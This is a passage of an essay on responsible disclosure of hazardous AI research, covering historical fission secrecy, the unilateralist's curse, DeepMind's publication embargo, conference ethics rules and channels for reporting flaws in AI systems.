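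Szilard and Fermi in effect waited until somebody else published. Byrnes's premise held, because three groups found the neutrons within weeks and anyone planning a reactor needed to know about them. Waiting delayed the Columbia groups by about a month and kept the result from nobody. It might have achieved more if Joliot-Curie had joined them, but one laboratory's refusal was enough to end the attempt.

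Withholding worked better in 1940, partly because the physicists were by then protecting measurements and methods that took effort to reproduce, and because they needed only a few journals to cooperate. Governments soon paid for large secret projects in which scientists could still correct one another's mistakes. A safety researcher who follows Leake's advice has no such project to join unless a laboratory or a government provides one.

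#### When silence gives the secret away

Attentive readers could also draw conclusions from the censorship itself. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, looked through foreign journals in early 1942 while serving in the air force. American and British papers on fission had disappeared, and the leading researchers seemed to have stopped publishing on it. He inferred that the work had become secret because it had military value, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

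His letter probably wasn't decisive, since Soviet spies had already obtained details of the British work. But his inference was correct, and he could make it because the change was so abrupt. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939 alone, and an ordinary loss of interest would not have stopped the papers so quickly.

A researcher can reduce the risk that her silence reveals a discovery by going quiet before she is known for the subject, or by continuing to publish harmless work. Withholding a whole class of results as a rule also reveals less than suddenly withholding one of them. Large AI companies already withhold many of their methods, so their silence about one more is weak evidence of a discovery. Outsiders could infer more from an academic group that had published monthly and then stopped, especially if they had software that tracks which authors have gone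 quiet.

#### Where the comparison with AI fails

Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* shows how quickly people cite the fission case and how much they disagree about it. When Aaronson, a computer scientist, heard that Google would withhold its quantum circuits, he thought of Frisch and Peierls, who had kept their calculation private only a year after others had published freely on fission. The cryptographers and security experts he most respected objected strongly. They told him that they had decades of experience with such decisions and that the answer was to publish, even if this frightened people who still used vulnerable systems.

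Owners of systems vulnerable to quantum attack can switch to quantum-resistant cryptography, and fear may persuade them to do it sooner. In 1940, nobody could have made a city able to withstand an atomic bomb. A new direction in AI research often falls between these cases, because safety researchers may eventually learn to control the systems it leads to but can't yet offer a fix that people could install.

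AI also presents fewer physical obstacles than the bomb did. After the Paris papers, a government that had the idea still needed uranium, enormous factories and years of engineering to build a weapon. A leading AI company already owns most of what it needs to test a new training method. Keeping the idea secret therefore gives more protection in AI, and a leak causes harm sooner.

An agreement to delay publication is also harder to arrange in AI research. Breit could reach most of the important papers through a few editors, whereas an AI researcher can post a paper online immediately without asking anyone. Breit's colleagues agreed to wait because of the war, and they lost little by doing so. AI researchers get jobs, funding and customers by showing what they have found, often before anyone knows whether it is dangerous.

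## Who decides, and the rules in machine-learning research

The last premise of the case for publishing early is that the researcher is entitled to decide. An AI researcher can post a paper online without anyone's consent, so if several people have the same idea, the one most eager to publish decides for all of them.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what goes wrong when each of several people can act alone. They assume that everyone wants what is best for everyone, and that people disagree only because each may misjudge the consequences. Let p be the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful idea safe to publish. If N people judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

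1 − (1 − p)^N

If each researcher independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing a harmful idea, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 41 percent in a group of five and 65 percent in a group of ten. This can happen even if nobody in the group is selfish or reckless.

Few researchers will misjudge an obviously catastrophic idea, but someone in a group will nearly always misjudge one that is only slightly harmful. Suppose each researcher's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each has a 16 percent chance of thinking publication worthwhile, and the chance that at least one of four will publish is 50 percent.

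Researchers who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the unilateralist's curse. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance that at least one of ten researchers would publish would be no higher than the chance that a single researcher would.

A researcher who argues that others will find the idea anyway is also arguing that many people could publish it, so she should ask why none of them has. Suppose two colleagues considered the same idea and didn't publish because they thought it would do harm. Suppose also that each of the three is independently right nine times out of ten, and that harmful and helpful ideas are equally common. If she alone thinks publication would help, the odds are nine to one that she is wrong. The calculation fails if her colleagues had some other reason for not publishing, such as unfinished experiments.

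### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. These people could start by sharing their data and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. But when they disagree about whether to spread an idea, sharing it is part of the dispute.

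A researcher can also correct her own judgement without telling anyone. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so a careful bidder offers less than her own estimate. Similarly, a researcher should ask what the idea is probably worth if hers is the most optimistic estimate in the group. In one version of the model, the true values of ideas and the errors in researchers' estimates both follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher on her own should publish if her estimate is above zero. If two people could publish, each should do so only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if four could, only if it is above 1. Only about one idea in six has a true value above 1. In practice, she has to guess how many others have the idea, and she can seldom express the harm as a single number.

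The remaining remedy is for each member to keep their own opinion but let the group decide what to do. The group might follow an existing law or custom, or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each member can predict the result and act on it. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help, because one person's errors are as likely to favour silence as publication.

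The table compares four rules for five researchers, each assumed to have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging an idea in either direction.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful idea gets out | Chance that a helpful warning does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 41% | Almost zero |
| One chosen person decides | 10% | 10% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone must agree | Almost zero | 41% |

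Requiring everyone to agree only reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic person then decides. A majority vote is far less prone to either problem, as long as the voters' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same mistaken paper, the vote is no more reliable than one person's judgment.

It is also unclear who should vote. A vote limited to people able to publish leaves out anyone who stopped working on the subject because it looked dangerous, as well as the bank customers whose money is at risk. Bostrom and colleagues present arguments for including such people but don't settle the matter.

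Scientists have sometimes managed to decide collectively. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. The microbiologists knew who was doing this research and stopped it openly, whereas a researcher with a secret idea may not know who else has it and can't ask around without giving it away.

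### When deference suppresses a warning

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do harm, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that it isn't clear the principle would have done more good than harm in the past.

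They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers leaked. They add that if scholars in the past were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have usefully pushed them towards acting alone. Scientists may need less encouragement to do so now, because they win prizes for being original and first.

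A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people still face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion. The post recommends arguing about the specific harm an action might do instead of appealing to a general rule against acting alone. It also claims that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger. But even the scientists who wanted to create mirror life had largely missed its dangers.

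One reader of the post suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally" as a compromise. People who form their own opinions make different mistakes, and the majority vote in the table depends on this. Another reader pointed out that many of the officials who kept quiet about the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers revealed. Their silence was therefore poor evidence that a leak would harm the public. Deference is most reasonable when colleagues share the researcher's aims and gain nothing from silence, which an AI researcher can't assume if those colleagues hold shares in the company.

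### DeepMind's six-month embargo

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules to keep a competitive edge. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes this as a break with the laboratory's tradition of open research. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the new policy put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper should be published. Management blocked some papers altogether, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models, which ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* lists among the banned subjects.

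The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) mentions that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing the transformer now. Google made that design public in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a former researcher as saying that DeepMind now "cares more about product and less about getting research results out" for the public good.

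Six months is a long lead in AI, about twice the lag of the best open-weight models. Requiring several approvers also has the drawback shown in the last row of the table. If four people can each block a paper, and each independently blocks 10 percent of good ones, 34 percent of good papers are never published.

DeepMind's priorities have continued to change. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Google was overhauling the laboratory's research strategy. Over the previous year, most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins, had moved to other work, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. These reports show a change in what people work on, but not whether the embargo still applies. The change may make the embargo matter more if researchers who move closer to products produce more results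 that count as strategic.

### Telling a security embargo from a commercial one

An embargo can protect both the public and a company's profits, so outsiders have to judge it by how it works. In a security embargo, whoever found the flaw uses the delay to tell people who can reduce the harm. The delay ends when those people have acted, or at a deadline meant to make them act. Carlini and his colleagues waited about three months before publishing their attack on commercial language models and told the affected companies during that time. By contrast, a company that delays every "strategic" paper for a fixed period gives outsiders nothing to act on in the meantime.

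The kind of work a company withholds can also suggest its motive. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. There is no obvious security reason to hide a poor test score. Delaying the work on OpenAI's weaknesses could be justified, but only if DeepMind told OpenAI about them, because otherwise OpenAI's users stayed exposed.

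Outsiders could judge Google's handling of its quantum circuits much more easily, because the company had announced what it was withholding and why. They have nothing to examine when a company blocks a paper without announcing it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposes making such decisions visible. A committee would review each restriction on safety research and publish its existence and the basic reason for it. The members would sign the public log by name. If someone contested the decision, a new committee would review it, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original review. A company's own safety team could replace an outside expert when the subject is proprietary, but the more serious claims would still require a named external reviewer.

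The proposal works only if publishing the reason doesn't defeat the restriction, which is doubtful for some ideas. Competitors could learn from a log entry about "a cheaper way to train large models" that one exists and roughly where to look, which is how existence disclosures give secrets away. The committee could delay such entries or publish only yearly totals, but then nobody outside could contest a decision in time. A log would still be useful for checking a laboratory's claim to be protecting the public, which would be hard to believe if most of its restrictions concerned its products and few concerned dangerous capabilities.

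### A warning or a bid for credit

Commercial motives usually favour delay, while academic ones favour speed. A researcher who publishes first gets the credit, and she may sincerely believe that she is warning people. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (October 2026), a paper about manipulating the sources that AI search engines cite, acknowledges that attackers could use its findings. It gives three reasons for publishing them anyway: companies were already selling this kind of manipulation, the measurements would help defenders more than attackers, and without them nobody could judge how serious the problem was. The paper withholds the templates for producing the content.

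These are good reasons, and the existence of a market is better evidence that others already had the technique than most researchers can offer. But none of them justifies publishing the paper without first giving a private warning. The people who weighed the benefits to defenders also stood to get credit for the paper.

Many papers give much less explanation. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 57 percent of the papers, the authors recognised that others could misuse the work, but only 15 percent reported a concrete countermeasure, or 33 percent if general advice on defence is counted. Although 44 percent stated both harms and benefits, just 7 percent documented how the authors had weighed them and reached a decision. Authors may have thought about the matter more than they wrote down, and some of the 43 percent of papers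 without code may have left it out for security reasons without saying so.

An outsider can look for signs that a researcher was willing to give up some credit for the sake of safety. The researcher might have told defenders first, left out impressive details that only an attacker needs, or let a defender choose the publication date. If she only wants to prove she was first, she can post a cryptographic fingerprint of her paper, a short code from which nobody can recover the text, and publish later. But a fingerprint brings no citations, and a competitor who publishes in the meantime will probably get most of the attention.

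A researcher who wants credit for a warning may still be right. Many people look for software flaws because they enjoy the recognition, and their work makes users safer. But the motive is a reason for someone else to check the researcher's argument before publication, and conferences are the obvious place to look for such a check.

### What the conferences require

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, published recommendations on responsible publication. It asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work, and conferences to consider them in peer review. The recommendations were voluntary, and conferences set the rules that authors now have to follow.

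| Conference | What authors write about risks | Rule on reporting flaws | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | The known or expected consequences, in a checklist or a separate section | Follow the disclosure procedure of the system's owner | Programme committee, advised by ethics reviewers |
| ICML 2026 | A discussion of risks directly tied to the work | None of its own; refers authors to the NeurIPS code | Reviewers, who flag papers for ethics review |
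| USENIX Security 2026 | A compulsory appendix on ethics, up to one page long | Tell the responsible party as soon as the flaw is found, or justify the delay | Reviewers and chairs, who may reject the paper |
| USENIX Security 2027 | An optional but "strongly encouraged" appendix | The 2026 guidelines, offered as guidance | Chairs and committee, who may reject the paper |

NeurIPS and ICML are two of the largest machine-learning conferences. USENIX Security is a leading computer security conference that also accepts papers on attacks against AI systems.

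In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to reject work that breaks its code of ethics, revoke a paper's published status and inform the authors' employers. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) explains that these reviewers mainly assess papers the programme committee has flagged, and only give advice. The committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases it gave the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

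ICML's *Research Ethics* expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks and explain their decisions, but lets them leave out speculative risks from general-purpose methods. This exemption is sensible for most papers, since nobody can list every misuse of a better way to train a neural network. But some of the most worrying research directions are general-purpose methods with uncertain effects, and their authors may use the exemption too. ICML doesn't count the impact statement towards the page limit, so lack of space doesn't justify omitting other risks.

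USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) set the most demanding rules. Authors had to consider everyone the research might affect, describe the harms they had not prevented, and explain separately why they had done the research and why they were publishing it. They could not rely on earlier papers having done something similar. The organisers also reminded authors that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished research.

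USENIX followed the usual reasoning behind coordinated disclosure and expected researchers to report flaws at once. Researchers who had not done so before submitting a paper had to argue convincingly that the delay was better for users. If a flaw affected many organisations, USENIX suggested reporting it through a coordinator such as CISA. Papers also had to state whom the researchers had told and what had happened.

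The organisers made the ethics appendix optional for the 2027 conference. According to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), issued in July, they expect established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis, so authors and reviewers can concentrate on work with new or substantial risks. However, authors now judge whether their own work is routine, and those who underestimate a danger are the least likely to write the appendix. The committee can still ask for more information or reject the paper.

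#### Openness and timing

Conferences also want others to be able to check results. NeurIPS asks for enough information to reproduce them, which makes it difficult to publish a result while withholding the method. USENIX expects authors to share code and data but accepts some reasons for holding them back, such as the risk that attackers could use a method before anyone has deployed a defence. If a paper was accepted in the first round for 2026, its authors could also ask for an embargo until the conference opened on 12 August, about seven months after the final version was due.

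None of these conferences controls when an idea first becomes public. NeurIPS provides a template for papers that authors want to post online, and USENIX lets them post a paper or disclose a flaw during review. NeurIPS scheduled its main ethics review for 6 to 20 July 2026, and by then anyone might have downloaded a dangerous paper. Rejecting it could deny the authors a publication but could not withdraw the idea. The rules influence disclosure mostly in advance, by making researchers expect questions.

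### Reporting a flaw in an AI system

Under conference rules, a researcher should report a flaw, but the system's owner decides the details. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI systems, run by AI companies, security organisations and groups that record AI incidents. The table gives the findings for three leading laboratories, each of which accepts reports only about its own systems.

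| Reporting channel | What it covers | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Allowed |
| Google's reward programme for AI flaws | Vulnerabilities | No | Allowed |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | Allowed |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents | No | No |

Many AI researchers didn't know that these reporting channels existed or which one to use. Google distinguishes four kinds of attack that use a model's instructions and accepts three of them in its reward programme. It sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Some people give up and post the flaw on social media. Longpre and colleagues attribute this to poor reporting channels, though posting publicly also attracts more attention than submitting a form.

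The laboratories have stricter policies for flaws they find in other people's software, such as the shorter deadlines that Anthropic and Google's Project Zero are introducing. A deadline works because the finder can embarrass the vendor. When a laboratory discovers a weakness in its own model, it is also the vendor, so nobody outside can hold it to a deadline.

#### One flaw in many models

A software flaw is usually in one program, even if many companies distribute it, but a prompt that makes one language model ignore its safety rules may work on several, because developers train their models in similar ways. The finder then has to notify each developer separately, using forms that require different information. A single developer may also offer the same model in several versions, through its own website and in other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed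 to know the version and how the reporter had accessed it, but most forms request only the model's name.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports of flaws on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. A researcher who tells only one company may therefore protect only that company's users.

Language models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often correct the faulty lines of a program and confirm that the attack no longer works, but an undesirable behaviour in a language model has no such lines to correct. The developer can train the model further or add a filter, but a slightly different request may still succeed, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can go on using the old version. This makes it hard to say when an embargo should end. An embargo that lasts until every developer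 has a complete fix may never end, while a set deadline may leave some models exposed.

Telling more developers also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten companies had an independent 5 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 percent. The finder has to weigh that risk against leaving some companies unwarned.

#### The FLARE-AI proposal

FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting AI flaws, meant to replace many others. It covers every kind of flaw, including those that have not yet caused harm. The answers to a few opening questions determine which questions follow, and only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can keep the finished report or send it, in a machine-readable format, to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The system stores nothing by default, so it holds no central collection of unrepaired flaws for an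 attacker to find.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, about a form for reporting flaws between June and August 2025. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the team changed confusing terms and added missing options. This is good evidence that the form is usable. The team leaves it to later research to test whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Most of the experts were in North America and Europe, which matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

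The form helps more with notifying people than with timing. In the survey, only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, although recipients considered this essential for deciding what to repair first. Developers that receive the same report also need to agree on a publication date, because the first to publish a fix may reveal the flaw to attackers before the others have fixed it. An established coordinator such as CERT/CC could arrange this, but few AI researchers know that CERT/CC exists.

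#### Legal protection

A researcher who tests a company's model may break the company's terms of service, and the company could close her account or sue her. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow the company's rules. Each promise covers only that company's systems. If several companies' models might share a flaw, the researcher has to test them all to find out whom to warn, so she may need protection from every developer.

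Public authorities also offer some protection. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. The policy didn't prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could change it. It is also less clear that the policy covers researchers who test a model for problems other than security flaws, such as dangerous medical advice.

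USENIX will consider research that breached terms of service if the authors had weighed the risks and judged it appropriate. This helps them publish but gives them no legal defence. Sexual images of children are a harder problem, because someone who discovers that an image generator produces them may commit a crime by saving one as evidence. Few of the surveyed systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI screens for such material at the start and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. Longpre and colleagues still consider safe harbours essential, because a better reporting form doesn't settle who is liable.

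### An idea with no owner

Suppose the speech researcher had her idea today and wanted to follow all these rules. She would most need to reach people who work in banks, but the rules would not lead her to them. NeurIPS would send her to the procedures of the "system owners", but nobody owns the habit of recognising a person by voice. The laboratories accept reports about their own products, and she has found no flaw in any of those. FLARE-AI would accept her idea as a hazard, but it uses the affected AI system to work out whom to notify, and that system does not exist yet.

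NeurIPS would also expect her to state whether her method could help people commit fraud or impersonate others. That statement is useful to reviewers, but once the paper is published, fraudsters can also learn from it what the method is good for. ICML would expect a similar discussion, since fraud is a direct use of voice cloning. The researcher with an idea for training more capable models could more easily leave the danger out, because her method is general and its effects are speculative.

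The 2026 USENIX guidelines fit the dilemma best. She would have to consider the banks and their customers, explain her timing and be prepared not to publish. CISA might help her find the right people to warn, although it usually coordinates repairs to products. But USENIX Security covers the security of computer systems, and its organisers might reject a paper about speech as out of scope. The guidelines also don't cover how long she should wait if the banks never finish changing their procedures, or what she should do if half her colleagues think publishing would be a mistake.

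The conference rules apply only once she submits a paper. She can avoid them by posting the idea on her own website, unless an employer stops her, possibly for commercial reasons. They also don't apply if she keeps a dangerous idea to herself, and she then owes the banks no explanation, whereas an author who submits a paper on a software flaw has to explain any delay in reporting it.
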